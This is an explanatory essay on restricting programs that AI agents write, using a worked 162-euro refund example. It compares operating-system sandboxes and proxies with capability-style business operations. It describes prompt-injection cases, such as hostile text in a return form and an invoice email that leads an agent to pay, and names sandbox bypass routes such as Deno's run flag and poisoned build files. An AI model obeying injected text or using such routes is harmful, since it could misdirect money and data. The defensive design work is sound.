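# Permissions for programs written by AI agents: restricting the process and granting business operations

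## The permission problem and the two places to solve it

An AI agent is a language model that calls software tools one after another until it finishes a task. Agents do much of this work by writing programs, which often run without anyone having read them. Some of these programs run once and are discarded, while others stay in service for months as small applications. In both cases, someone has to decide in advance which data and services each program may access and which actions it may take, without the usual safeguard of a colleague reviewing the code.

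There are two places to make that decision. Process restriction limits the running program from outside, through the operating system, a container or a virtual machine. An administrator lists the files the program may open, the network hosts it may contact and the system calls (requests to the core of the operating system) it may make. The alternative is to give the program a fixed set of business operations, which are actions in the organisation's own terms, such as "read this customer's orders" or "issue a refund of up to 100 euros". Both approaches draw on ideas about access control that go back to the 1960s.

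### A refund of 162 euros

At an example shop, customer 2081 placed order 4417 for three items priced at 40, 60 and 120 euros. A 10% discount reduced the total from 220 to 198 euros, which the customer paid. The customer has now returned the last two items. They cost 180 euros before the discount, so the shop owes the customer 162 euros.

A support clerk asks an agent to handle a customer's refund, and the agent writes a program to do it. Under the shop's rules, a program may refund up to 100 euros alone, and a manager may approve up to 500. The refund here is 162 euros, so the program cannot pay it without a manager's approval. The program has to read the order (data access), work out the sum (calculation) and pay an amount above its limit (approval).

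If the clerk runs the program from her own account, it can open everything she can, including every customer's orders, her mail and the payment service. Ordinary operating systems work this way. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses the card game Solitaire to show how odd this is. The game only needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file, but it runs with all of the user's rights. It could search her email for something to sell without breaking any of the system's rules.

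People have mostly accepted this with software from a known vendor, but an AI-written program has no vendor and no track record. It can go wrong in two ways. The first is that the agent may make a mistake when writing it. If the agent forgets the discount, the program computes 180. If the agent leaves one filter out of a database query, "refund the returned items on order 4417" becomes "refund the returned items on every order", and the clerk's account has the rights to do either.

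The other danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a model's input and the model follows it as an instruction. A customer could write in the comments box of the shop's return form that the refund must go out in full, to a different card, and the agent reads the form before it writes the program. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four open-source agents that run on users' own machines and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted text in one shared context. Written security guidance does not fix this, because the guidance is also just text for the model to interpret, and later text can override it. These agents also hold their users' service credentials and keys.

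Pirch and colleagues left coding assistants out of their study because those products run in more tightly controlled environments, so the protection failures they found may not all apply there. Their starting point was to treat the model as an untrusted actor and have something else check its actions, and I think that applies to any coding assistant.

The remedy is an old principle called least privilege. Every program should run with only the rights its task requires. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), point out that those rights should cover as few resources as possible and go to as few holders as possible. In the shop, this means granting rights to one order for one run of one program, rather than to the clerk's account, which is far too broad a holder.

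### Lists and references

Most systems record rights in access control lists, which specify the accounts that may use each file or service and what each account may do. When a program requests a file by name, the system looks up the program's account on the file's list. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The standard example is opening a file in Unix, where the program passes a file name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the program's account.

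A capability, by contrast, is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource or operation and carries the right to use it. Miller and colleagues reject the view, common in textbooks, that lists and capabilities are equivalent because they are the columns and rows of the same table, with users down the side and resources across the top. A list is stored with the resource and refers to users, so a program must get the resource's name separately from the right to use it. They also observed that the list systems they knew assigned rights to whole accounts, never to individual running programs.

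Two Unix commands make the difference concrete. Both copy a file:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

The first command passes `cp` two strings. To turn them into files, `cp` needs the right to open any file the user might name, which means all of her files. In the second command, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat` already open. Today `cat` also runs with all the user's rights, but as Miller and Shapiro note, it needs only the two open files. A refund program is like `cp` if it receives a database password and the number 4417, and like `cat` if it receives only a reference to order 4417.

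### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The classic argument for capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy describes the accident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and calls his account nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory named SYSX. Its engineers made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in that directory, (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", the right to write to any file in its own directory. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The same directory held the billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and supplied it as the debugging file. The compiler passed the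 name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the billing records were lost when the debugging output overwrote them.

Hardy finds it hard to say who was at fault. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when someone added the license. Making the compiler refuse files in other directories would break a useful feature. Refusing every file in SYSX would block people with legitimate access to that directory, and refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Meanwhile, the rule for opening a file had grown to contain fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

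Tymshare tried to patch the problem with a new system call that let the compiler "switch hats" by stating whether it was acting on its own license or on the user's rights. If the compiler then requested the billing file on the user's rights, the request would fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and files were not the only things that needed protecting.

Hardy concluded that the compiler was a confused deputy because it acted on authority from two parties and could not keep the two apart. With capabilities, the compiler holds a reference to the statistics file from the start, and a user who wants debugging output passes it a reference to the file that should receive the output. A user without a capability for the billing file cannot pass one, and typing the name "(SYSX)BILL" does not open the file. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT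 Austin, describes how to do this in Unix. A launcher with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes the compiler its file descriptor, the number a process uses to refer to a file it has open. The compiler cannot gain access to additional files by guessing other numbers.

When a resource's name can't be separated from the right to use it, nobody can trick a program into using its own rights on a resource that the requester merely named. Miller and colleagues caution that a badly written program can still pick the wrong capability from those it holds, and that a program that tries each of its capabilities until one works is as easy to confuse as before.

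Recent work on agents uses the term "confused deputy", but not always in the same sense. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it formally. Let R be the set of permitted (actor, resource) pairs. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) is not. In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent has administrative access to the personnel database, which she lacks. The solution in this case is for the agent to act with the user's permissions instead of its own.

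That fix does little for the shop, where the clerk is allowed to read all those orders. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case closer to hers. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the read-only limit, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The service at the end of the chain can verify who is calling, but it cannot tell that the request came from a stranger's email. Unlike in the Tymshare case, the malicious request arrives inside a document, a probabilistic component makes the decision, and the authority is spread over several people and programs. *DelegateGuard* (2026) also treats the content an agent reads as the new route to the old problem.

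The program's permissions therefore have to be limited to what its task needs, not just to what its user is allowed to do. Some risk remains even then. If the refund program holds a capability to refund up to 100 euros on order 4417, hostile text in the comments box may still cause it to refund 100 euros that the shop does not owe, but cannot make it act on any other order.

### How a program comes to hold a reference

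Capabilities would be of little use if programs could pick them up anywhere. The object-capability model closes off the ways. In this model every object is a piece of code together with the references it holds, and objects can affect one another only by sending messages along those references. Miller, in his thesis *Robust Composition* (2006), asks how an object Bob can come to hold a reference to an object Carol, and finds four answers:

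- **Initial conditions.** Bob already holds the reference when the analysis begins. The shop's payment software had its connection to the bank before any refund program existed.
- **Parenthood.** Bob creates Carol, and at that moment only Bob can reach her. The refund program builds a list of prices, and no other code can touch the list unless the program shares it.
- **Endowment.** Alice holds a reference to Carol and creates Bob with that reference already inside. Trusted code starts the refund program with a reference to order 4417.
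- **Introduction.** Alice holds references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message that includes the one to Carol. After a manager agrees, trusted code could send the running program a reference good for a single refund of 162 euros.

Miller sums up the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". This is useful because a reviewer can work out the most that an unread program could reach by checking what access it started with and who can give it more, without understanding the code.

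The limit holds only if the program cannot get around the rules, and in common languages it can. C++ lets a program turn a number into a pointer, and Java's shared variables let objects interact other than through the references they hold. Either the language must be restricted or something outside the program must block these routes. The model also does not control plain data. Miller notes that anyone who knows a number has it, whether it is 7 or a private key. An order number in the program's text is therefore harmless if knowing it gives no access, but a payment password there risks being leaked.

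He also distinguishes permission from authority, which matters for anything that acts on a program's behalf. Suppose Bob has no permission to write to the password file, but Alice does, and she writes whatever Bob sends her. Bob then has authority over the file through Alice. In the shop, Alice's role is played by a broker, trusted code outside the AI-written program that checks and carries out business operations. If the broker pays any sum the refund program requests, the program controls all the money the broker can move, even if the program has no connection to the payment service.

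Linux has something it calls "capabilities", and they are a different thing. They divide up the powers of root, the all-powerful administrator account, into a fixed set of flags. One flag, CAP_CHOWN, lets a process change the owner of any file on the entire system. It refers to no particular file, so no one can use it to grant access to just one, and Miller and colleagues conclude that such flags cannot provide least privilege on their own. (AI researchers also speak of a model's capabilities, meaning its skills, which is a third sense.)

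### Files and hosts, orders and refunds

The shop can now write its rules for the refund program in either vocabulary.

| Part of the job | Files, hosts and system calls | Business operations |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the order (data access) | May connect to the order database's host | May read order 4417 of customer 2081 |
| Working out 162 euros (calculation) | No network; limits on memory and running time | None needed |
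| Paying it (approval) | May connect to the payment service's host | May refund up to 100 euros; up to 500 with a manager's approval |

The restrictions in the middle column are too coarse to control the size of a refund, which matters most to the shop. A refund of 162 euros and one of 16,200 go to the same host, so an allowlist of the only hosts the program may contact can't distinguish them. The controls in the right-hand column don't stop a program from filling the disk or, if it still runs in the clerk's account, reading her mail. The 100-euro limit works only if the program can't reach the payment service except through the broker, and process restriction is needed to block other routes.

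The two also differ in timing. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) argues that security fails as a separate concern because whoever handles it separately does not know what the least authority is, since that depends on the request. An administrator who sets up the shop's servers in January cannot know that two items from order 4417 will come back in October. When the clerk asks for the refund, the order, the customer and the most that the program could properly pay are all known. That is the time to write the program's grant, the set of permissions for this one program and purpose. The grant contains one order to read, one refund operation with a ceiling of 100 euros, a way to ask the manager for more, and an expiry time for all of it.

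## Restricting the process through the operating system

A running program can perform any computation in its own memory. To open a file, start another program or send data over a network, it must make a system call, which the kernel (the core of the operating system) either carries out or refuses. This applies even to code that nobody has read, so the kernel is a good place to enforce limits. The mechanisms for doing this differ mainly in how much information about a request they can use to allow or refuse it.

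### Checks inside the kernel

On Linux, seccomp runs a small filter before each system call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments and can allow or block the call. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter cannot follow pointers. A program that opens a file passes the kernel the memory address of the file's name, not the name itself, so a filter can stop the program from opening any file but can't block the billing file while permitting the order file. The limitation also prevents a program from passing the check with one file name and then changing it before the kernel uses it.

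The Linux kernel documentation describes system call filtering as a way to shrink the part of the kernel that a program can reach, and states that it "isn't a sandbox". For the refund program, a filter could block calls that refunds don't need, such as those that load kernel modules or inspect other programs' memory.

Landlock, another Linux mechanism, restricts access to files and folders. A launcher lists the kinds of access it wants to control, adds exceptions for particular folders and applies the rules to itself before it starts the program. The kernel then checks each attempt to open a file and refuses any controlled access that has no exception. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock*, the mechanism can also restrict TCP and UDP connections and signals to other processes. However, a connection rule specifies a port, not a host. The documentation's example permits port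 443, which HTTPS uses. A rule that lets the refund program reach the payment service through that port also lets it reach every other HTTPS server on the internet that uses it.

Older kernels support fewer of these rights, so the documentation recommends a best-effort approach, in which the launcher checks which restrictions the kernel supports and applies those. This suits a developer who wants to protect users on whatever machines they own. But a shop that depends on a particular rule should check that its server can enforce it.

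Namespaces take a different approach and change what the program can find in the first place. The usual tool is bubblewrap, whose command is `bwrap`. According to the manual page, Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, it starts with a completely empty file system that disappears when the last process exits, and the launcher then adds folders one by one. It can also give the program its own list of processes and its own network. For a refund program that works only on local files, the command could be:

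`bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 --bind /srv/refunds/4417 /work --unshare-net /usr/bin/python3 /work/refund.py`

The program gets the system's software read-only, the folder for order 4417 under the name `/work`, and a network with no outside connection. The clerk's mail folder does not exist in this environment, so keeping the program out of it doesn't require a rule that could be wrong. But the protection depends entirely on the arguments passed to bubblewrap, according to its documentation. For example, `--bind / /` would make the whole disk visible to the program.

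On macOS, Seatbelt does a similar job. A launcher passes a profile to the `sandbox-exec` command, and the kernel checks the program's file and network operations against that profile. Willison (2025) found `sandbox-exec` "grossly under-documented", although it is part of the operating system.

All these limits also apply to any programs that the restricted program starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this as the main reason to work at the operating-system level. An agent product can inspect a command before running it, but it loses control once the command starts another program. If the product blocks the download tool `curl`, for example, an agent can write a Python script that opens the same connection. A kernel rule against that connection blocks both `curl` and the script.

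### A process that keeps only its open files

Capsicum, which has been part of the FreeBSD operating system since version 9, comes much closer to the capabilities described in the previous section. A process that enters Capsicum's capability mode loses every right it had through its user's account and keeps only the file descriptors it already holds. Flags can limit what a descriptor allows, for example to reading. Another process can later send the restricted process more descriptors, which Miller calls introduction. In the earlier example of `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, `cat` could not open a third file if it ran in capability mode.

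In the shop, a launcher could open a file containing order 4417 and pass it to the refund program, which could not then open order 4418 even if it had the number. Payment is harder to restrict because the launcher would have to give the program an open connection to the payment service, and the program could send any request over it. An operating system handles files and connections, so its references can refer only to those.

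### A second kernel

With all the mechanisms so far, the program and the host share one kernel. A flaw in that kernel could let the program escape every rule at once. gVisor and virtual machines reduce this risk by adding a second kernel.

gVisor is an ordinary program that reimplements most of Linux's system calls. It intercepts the calls of the program inside it, handles them itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. A virtual machine goes further and runs a complete guest operating system on a simulated computer, which software known as a hypervisor provides. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel still has to get through the hypervisor. The price is a slower start and more memory.

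NVIDIA's AI Red Team recommends a separate kernel but does not require it. Its mandatory controls are limits on network access and blocks on writing outside the project's folder and on changing configuration files. The same priorities suit the shop, because a program in a flawless virtual machine could still pay out any sum if it had unrestricted access to the payment service.

### Host names and the network proxy

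A proxy can enforce the rule "may contact the payment service", which can't be expressed with a port number or a choice between "network" and "no network". The sandbox closes every direct route to the network and leaves one connection, to a proxy outside. Settings such as `HTTPS_PROXY` configure the program's network libraries to use it. The program sends the proxy the name of the host it needs to reach, and the proxy checks that name against an allowlist. A program that ignores the settings cannot connect directly, provided the sandbox has closed the direct routes.

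In the allowlist rules for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, `*.example.com` covers subdomains but not `example.com` itself, while `**.example.com` covers both. A "deny" rule always overrides an "allow" rule. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises against turning the network on with the proxy off under Codex's older settings, because commands then have unrestricted network access.

Attackers can also get around a list of permitted names through DNS rebinding, in which someone who controls a permitted name's address records points the name at a machine inside the company. Codex looks up each name first and refuses those that resolve to private addresses. OpenAI says this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, which would require the proxy to keep using the address it checked throughout the connection. For its own staff, OpenAI permits the destinations it expects Codex to need, blocks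 some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### What coding agents permit by default

Codex runs commands under limits that the user controls (Bolin, 2026, *Inside the Codex sandbox*). It uses Seatbelt on macOS and a combination of bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, with Landlock as a fallback. Its built-in `:workspace` profile lets commands write in temporary folders and in the workspace (the current project's folder), since a coding agent is of little use if it cannot edit the project. Writing elsewhere is riskier because some files run automatically. NVIDIA gives the example of `.zshrc`, whose commands run outside any sandbox whenever the user opens a terminal.

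Two folders inside the workspace stay read-only for much the same reason. `.git` holds the project's history and scripts that Git may run, and `.codex` holds settings for Codex. OpenAI's *Permissions* recommends building custom profiles on top of the built-in ones so that the custom profiles keep these safeguards.

Reading is much less restricted. By default, OpenAI lets Codex read files almost anywhere on the machine. OpenAI points out that an agent needs to read the folders that hold compilers and other common tools, but that need doesn't justify access to personal files such as the user's tax returns. A stricter profile can block reads everywhere on the disk except in the folders that hold the tools.

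Network access is off by default, and OpenAI warns users who turn it on that an agent may fetch hostile instructions and follow them. Keeping it off also makes broad read access to files less dangerous, because a command that finds a private key has no direct way to send it anywhere.

A sandboxed program can still cause harm with the network off. OpenAI tells users to treat writes to scripts, build steps and package-manager hooks as sensitive, because other tools or people may run those files later, outside the sandbox. For instance, many JavaScript projects keep their code formatter in a folder named `node_modules` inside the workspace. A sandboxed command can alter the formatter, which the developer will later run with her full permissions. Similarly, the refund program could leave the shop's clerk a spreadsheet containing a malicious macro.

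Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three containment patterns for different users. In the company's chat product, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container whose files last only for the session. This never puts the user's own machine at risk, but it also means Claude cannot work on the files there.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the developer's machine inside a Seatbelt or bubblewrap sandbox. A process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox's limits, so a persuasive injected prompt or a careless click can let a command run without those limits. Anthropic accepts this risk because the typical user is a developer who can judge a shell command.

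The third product, Claude Cowork, is for general office work, and Anthropic does not expect its users to judge shell commands. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that contains only Claude's settings folder and the folders the user selects. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop out and left the code it executes inside. The company considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still controls the code's access to files and the network.

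Users can share a folder with Cowork as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Read-only would suit a folder of return forms. The no-delete mode would keep a program from removing the shop's records, though a program that can write to a file can presumably still corrupt its contents. Anthropic also warns developers of similar systems about symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. A link inside a shared folder can point outside it, so the system has to follow the link before checking the location.

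GitLab uses Anthropic's open-source sandbox to apply default restrictions to its Duo agents, which run on customers' build machines. If the sandbox doesn't start, the job runs without those restrictions unless an administrator has forbidden that.

| Product | Reading files | Changing files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, `:workspace` profile | Almost anywhere | Workspace and temporary folders, except folders such as `.git` and `.codex` | Off |
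| Claude Code | Allowed | Workspace | Off |
| Claude Cowork | Selected folders and Claude's settings | Depends on how the user shares each folder | Hosts on an allowlist |
| GitLab Duo | No access to `~/.ssh`, where login keys are | Working folder and `/tmp` | The local machine, GitLab's own services and approved domains |

### Deno and the limits of a language runtime

A language runtime can enforce similar rules without help from the operating system. Deno, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript, gives a program no access to files, the network or other programs unless the person who starts it adds a flag. The shop could write:

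`deno run --allow-read=./4417 --allow-net=10.0.0.12,payments.example refund.ts`

The program can read one folder and contact two hosts, and anything else causes an error. A program can also give up a permission it no longer needs, for example after reading its settings. The rules still apply to files and hosts, as in the kernel, but Deno checks them in its own JavaScript layer, which makes two of its flags dangerous.

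`--allow-run` lets a program start other programs, and Deno's limits do not apply to those. Deno's *Security and permissions* singles out `--allow-run=deno` as the worst case, because the program can start a second copy of Deno with `--allow-all`. Permitting only one harmless tool is safer, unless the program can also write to the folder that holds the tool, because it could then replace the tool with its own code. `--allow-ffi` has a similar effect because it lets the program load libraries of machine code, which make system calls directly and bypass Deno's checks. Deno advises treating both flags as equivalent to full access.

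Kernel limits do not have this weakness, because they also apply to every program that the restricted process starts, directly or indirectly. Deno recommends adding operating-system restrictions and a virtual machine or gVisor when running untrusted code. As an exception to the network restriction, a Deno program can import modules from the internet without any network flag if their addresses are written out in its source. The imported code runs under the same limits as the rest of the program.

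An organisation can replace the flags with a separate process that answers each of Deno's permission checks. Deno calls this process a "permission broker". It receives the type of access and a value such as a file name, and replies "allow" or "deny". Unlike a broker in the sense of the previous section, it does not carry out the operation itself.

### Keeping credentials away from the program

To issue a refund, a program has to prove to the payment service that it acts for the shop. The simplest way is to put a secret key in the program's environment, where the program can read it. Anyone who gets the key can generally use it from another computer until the shop cancels it. Even without an attack, the program may leak the key by writing it to a log.

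Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) considers a partial remedy, in which the program receives a token that proves its identity and exchanges it for a very short-lived key. But many services do not support such tokens, and the program still holds a usable key for a while. Cloudflare's own solution is to have a proxy add the key:

1. The program sends its request without a key, or with a placeholder.
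2. The proxy, outside the sandbox, checks which host the request is for.
3. If the host has a key on file, the proxy adds the key to the request's headers.
4. The proxy sends the request on to the service.

The proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request before it can add anything to it. The sandbox must therefore trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read everything the program sends to that host.

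Nono, an open-source sandbox built on Landlock and Seatbelt, applies the same idea to single tool calls. According to Help Net Security's *Nono*, each tool receives a "phantom" credential and access to only the files and network destinations its task needs. These permissions expire when the call ends, while the kernel limits last for the life of the process. A proxy fetches the real key from the operating system's keychain or a password manager and adds it only to requests for the approved service. Anthropic likewise keeps users' credentials in the host's keychain and gives Cowork's virtual machine a token that has fewer rights, lasts one session, and can be canceled separately.

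These arrangements stop a program from stealing the key but not from misusing it. While the refund program runs, the proxy adds the shop's key to every request the program sends to the payment service. This makes the proxy a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

### A profile for the refund program

Suppose the shop runs the refund program in Codex's sandbox, with the folder for order 4417 as its workspace. The folder contains the program, a copy of the return form and an empty folder named `out`. Both the order database and the payment service accept requests over HTTP, and a separate proxy adds the keys. In the format of OpenAI's permission profiles, the rules could look like this:

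```toml
default_permissions = "refund-4417"

[permissions.refund-4417.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.refund-4417.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "read"
"out" = "write"

[permissions.refund-4417.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.refund-4417.network.domains]
"10.0.0.12" = "allow"
"payments.example" = "allow"
```

The top line selects the profile. `":root" = "deny"` blocks access to the entire disk, including the clerk's mail and saved passwords. The lines below it restore access to parts of the disk, because a more specific rule overrides a broader one. `":minimal" = "read"` allows reading the system files that common tools need. Python would not start without them.

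`"." = "read"` lets the program read its own folder but not change it, so it can't rewrite its code or the customer's return form. `"out" = "write"` gives it one folder where it can save a receipt. Write permission in these profiles also allows deletion, so the shop should keep nothing else in that folder.

`enabled = true` turns the network on, and without the domain rules below it would open the network completely. `10.0.0.12` is the shop's order database, which has a private address. Codex blocks private addresses unless a rule names them exactly, and naming this one is safer than using the setting `allow_local_binding`, which switches off the protection for all of them. The rule for `10.0.0.12` does not limit which orders the program can read. The profile format also has no setting for memory or running time, so the shop has to limit those elsewhere, for example through Linux control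 groups.

That leaves `payments.example`. A correct program sends the payment service a request containing:

`{"order": 4417, "cents": 16200}`

Suppose the agent made a common mistake and converted euros to cents twice. The program would then send:

`{"order": 4417, "cents": 1620000}`

This is a refund of 16,200 euros. The domain rule can't distinguish between the two requests, and neither can the kernel's checks. Both requests involve the same sequence of system calls, so a seccomp filter treats them the same way, and both use port 443, so Landlock does too. The shop depends on the payment service to refuse the larger one.

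The line therefore permits every request that the shop's key permits. A payment service may offer a restricted key that can issue refunds but not send money to new accounts, and the shop should use one if it can. The restricted key would still allow refunds on other customers' orders. After files left Cowork through a permitted host, Anthropic also came to think of each allowlist entry as a grant of every function available at that host.

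A proxy that decrypts the requests can be more selective. Cloudflare shows a rule that permits only GET requests, the type that normally just reads data. The refund program could look up a payment under that rule but never refund one. To permit some refunds and block others, someone has to program the proxy to read the message itself. In the style of Cloudflare's code, a rule for one host could be:

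```js
"payments.example": async (request, env) => {
  const refund = await request.clone().json();
  if (refund.order !== 4417 || refund.cents > 10000) {
    return new Response("Not allowed", { status: 403 });
  }
  const headers = new Headers(request.headers);
  headers.set("authorization", env.PAYMENT_KEY);
  return fetch(request, { headers });
}
```

This blocks refunds on other orders and single refunds above 100 euros, but it leaves at least two gaps. If a request leaves out the amount, the comparison with 10,000 is false and the request passes. Some payment services then refund the whole payment, which here would be 198 euros. The program can also send separate requests for 100 and 62 euros, each within the limit, and the customer gets 162 euros without a manager's approval.

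To close these gaps, the proxy has to reject requests without a valid amount, keep a running total for each order, and recognise any other request at the same host that can move money. Some products already do some of this. For example, Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) reports that AWS's Strands Box can cap a payments service at 100 dollars a day. But the shop's rule depends on the order and on whether a manager has agreed, which a daily cap doesn't take into account. Someone at the shop would have to write that rule in terms of the payment company's message format and revise it whenever the format changes.

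## Giving the program business operations instead of general access

The shop can give the program no connection to the payment service. Instead, the broker provides a few functions, such as "refund this many cents", and makes the payment itself. The shop can then write its refund rule in a few lines of its own code rather than in the payment company's message format.

### Designing the refund operations

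The designer starts by listing what the job needs, in words the shop's staff would use. The refund program must read the order, pay the customer and ask a manager when the amount is above its limit. It doesn't need to search for orders or change a customer's address, so those operations stay off the list even if the shop's systems offer them. Calculating the 162 euros needs no operation because arithmetic requires no access.

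Each item on the list then becomes a typed function, whose signature states the kind of data that goes in and comes out. A first attempt in TypeScript might be:

```ts
readOrder(orderId: number): Promise<Order>
refund(orderId: number, card: string, cents: number): Promise<Receipt>
askManager(orderId: number, cents: number, reason: string): Promise<Approval>
```

(`Promise` means the result arrives later.) The program chooses the value of every parameter, and a mistake or an injected instruction can lead it to choose badly. With these signatures, the program could refund order 4418, or send money to a card whose number an attacker typed into the comments box.

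The designer therefore goes through the parameters and fixes in the broker whatever the program must not choose. The clerk's request already determines the order, and the shop always refunds to the card that paid. That leaves:

```ts
interface RefundJob {
  readOrder(): Promise<Order>
  refund(cents: number): Promise<Receipt>
  askManager(cents: number, reason: string): Promise<ApprovedRefund>
}

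interface ApprovedRefund {
  pay(): Promise<Receipt>
}
```

The program can't refund another order because it has no way to specify that order's number. If the manager agrees, `askManager` returns a new capability that allows one payment. Its `pay` function takes no amount, so the program can't get approval for 162 euros and then pay 400.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives similar signatures for a simulated bank and a simulated shop. The bank's `sendMoney` lets the program choose the recipient and the amount. The shop's `returnDeliveredOrderItems` takes an order, a list of items and a payment method, but no amount, because the shop's system handles the money. With a function like that, the refund program could not leave out the discount. However, the broker would have to contain every pricing rule. Where promotions change too often for that,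 the program has to calculate the refund, and the broker can only limit the amount.

The type `number` allows 1,620,000, negative amounts and fractions of a cent, so the broker has to enforce limits by checking the amount on each call. Like the proxy, it also needs a running total of refunds for the order. The total should include refunds that a manager approved. Otherwise the program could follow an approved refund of 162 euros with another 36 on its own authority, which would return everything the customer paid.

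Two calls can arrive at the same moment, so before it pays, the broker has to add the amount to the total in a single step that no other call can interrupt. If the payment service doesn't answer, the program will probably try again, so the broker has to recognise the second attempt as the same refund. Silverlock's rule in *The Agent Access Model* is that the trusted code should build the complete request, including the recipient and every argument that affects its scope, then freeze it, check it and send that same request. If the broker checks one version and sends another, it can approve a refund of 100 euros and pay a different amount.

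The last step is to remove every other route to the outside, which the network layer does in Silverlock's model. For the refund program, the Codex profile would lose its rules for the order database and the payment service. The program would hold no database password or payment key, and its only connection would be to the broker.

### Operations that are too broad or too small

A designer in a hurry may offer the program one of these:

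```ts
runQuery(sql: string): Promise<Row[]>
callApi(method: string, path: string, body: object): Promise<object>
```

A general operation such as `runQuery` takes up one line in a list of permissions, but its arguments can express almost any request. It lets the program do anything the database account can do, including running a query that refunds every order because it lacks a filter. To limit those queries, the broker would have to parse SQL, just as the proxy would.

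A broad operation can also go unnoticed among narrow ones. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai connect an agent to a software project's documentation server, which gives the agent's program four functions. Three fetch or search the project's documentation and code, and the fourth, `fetch_generic_url_content`, fetches any web address. The program runs in a sandbox with no internet access, but it can use this function to read any public page, and it could send data out by including it in the address. A reviewer who checked only the sandbox's settings would miss this.

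Cloudflare, a network and hosting company, deliberately offers a very general operation. According to Tomé and Curry's *Code Mode*, the company's programming interface has over 2,500 endpoints, and describing each one would fill the model's context. So its server has two functions, `search()` and `execute()`, which take about 1,000 tokens to describe. This makes the interface short enough for a model to read, but doesn't limit what the model's code may do. Cloudflare tells developers that executing code "does not replace authorization" and that the handlers behind the functions have to enforce permissions and approvals.

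The opposite mistake is to wrap every endpoint in its own function. Nobody can review 2,500 functions, and splitting an action into small ones can hide the risk. Suppose the shop offered `setRefundAmount`, `setRefundCard` and `submitRefund`. None looks dangerous alone, and the 100-euro rule does not belong to any one of them. An operation should cover the whole action that the shop has a rule about, which here is a refund.

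A useful test of an operation is whether the reviewer can state its worst outcome in a sentence. The worst outcome of `refund(cents)` is that the customer of order 4417 receives up to 100 euros that the shop does not owe. The worst outcome of `runQuery` is that the program runs the most harmful query the database permits.

The review is also needed only once per kind of task. Silverlock proposes task templates, which a person defines in advance and each run fills in, so the number of policies grows with the number of kinds of work, not the number of runs. The shop would review `RefundJob` once and use it for every refund.

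### An object reference inside one runtime

If the program and the broker run on the same platform, the capability can be an ordinary object in the program's memory. Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small JavaScript programs, works this way. A trusted "loader" Worker starts a Dynamic Worker containing the code the agent has just written. Each Dynamic Worker runs in its own isolate, a separate environment inside the JavaScript engine V8. An isolate starts within milliseconds and needs a few megabytes of memory, so Varda and Pai create a new one for every piece of code and throw it away afterwards.

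In the style of Cloudflare's *Bindings*, the shop's broker could contain:

```js
export class RefundJob extends WorkerEntrypoint {
  async refund(cents) {
    const { orderId } = this.ctx.props;
    if (!Number.isSafeInteger(cents) || cents <= 0) {
      throw new Error("Invalid amount");
    }
    await reserve(orderId, cents, 10000);
    return payOriginalCard(orderId, cents);
  }
}
```

`reserve` and `payOriginalCard` are the shop's own functions. The first adds the amount to the order's running total and throws an error if the total would go above 10,000 cents. The loader then starts the program:

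```js
const job = ctx.exports.RefundJob({ props: { orderId: 4417 } });

const worker = env.LOADER.load({
  compatibilityDate: "2026-10-01",
  mainModule: "refund.js",
  modules: { "refund.js": agentCode },
  env: { JOB: job },
  globalOutbound: null,
});
```

The program receives a stub, a reference to the `RefundJob` object, under the name `JOB`. When it calls `this.env.JOB.refund(5000)`, the method runs in the loader. Only the loader can read `props`, so the program cannot see or change the order number stored there. Cloudflare states that stubs have no global identifier and that nobody can forge a stub, so a program can get one only by receiving it. Cloudflare's commercial platform therefore enforces Miller's rule that only connectivity begets connectivity. The platform can also pass references between programs, so `askManager` could return an `ApprovedRefund` by reference too.

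The line `globalOutbound: null` blocks the program's network access, so JavaScript's usual functions for opening connections throw errors. Cloudflare's *Egress control* describes a less strict setting that sends the program's requests through a gateway, much like the proxy that adds keys. This suits a program that has to use ordinary web requests, but judging each request is again difficult.

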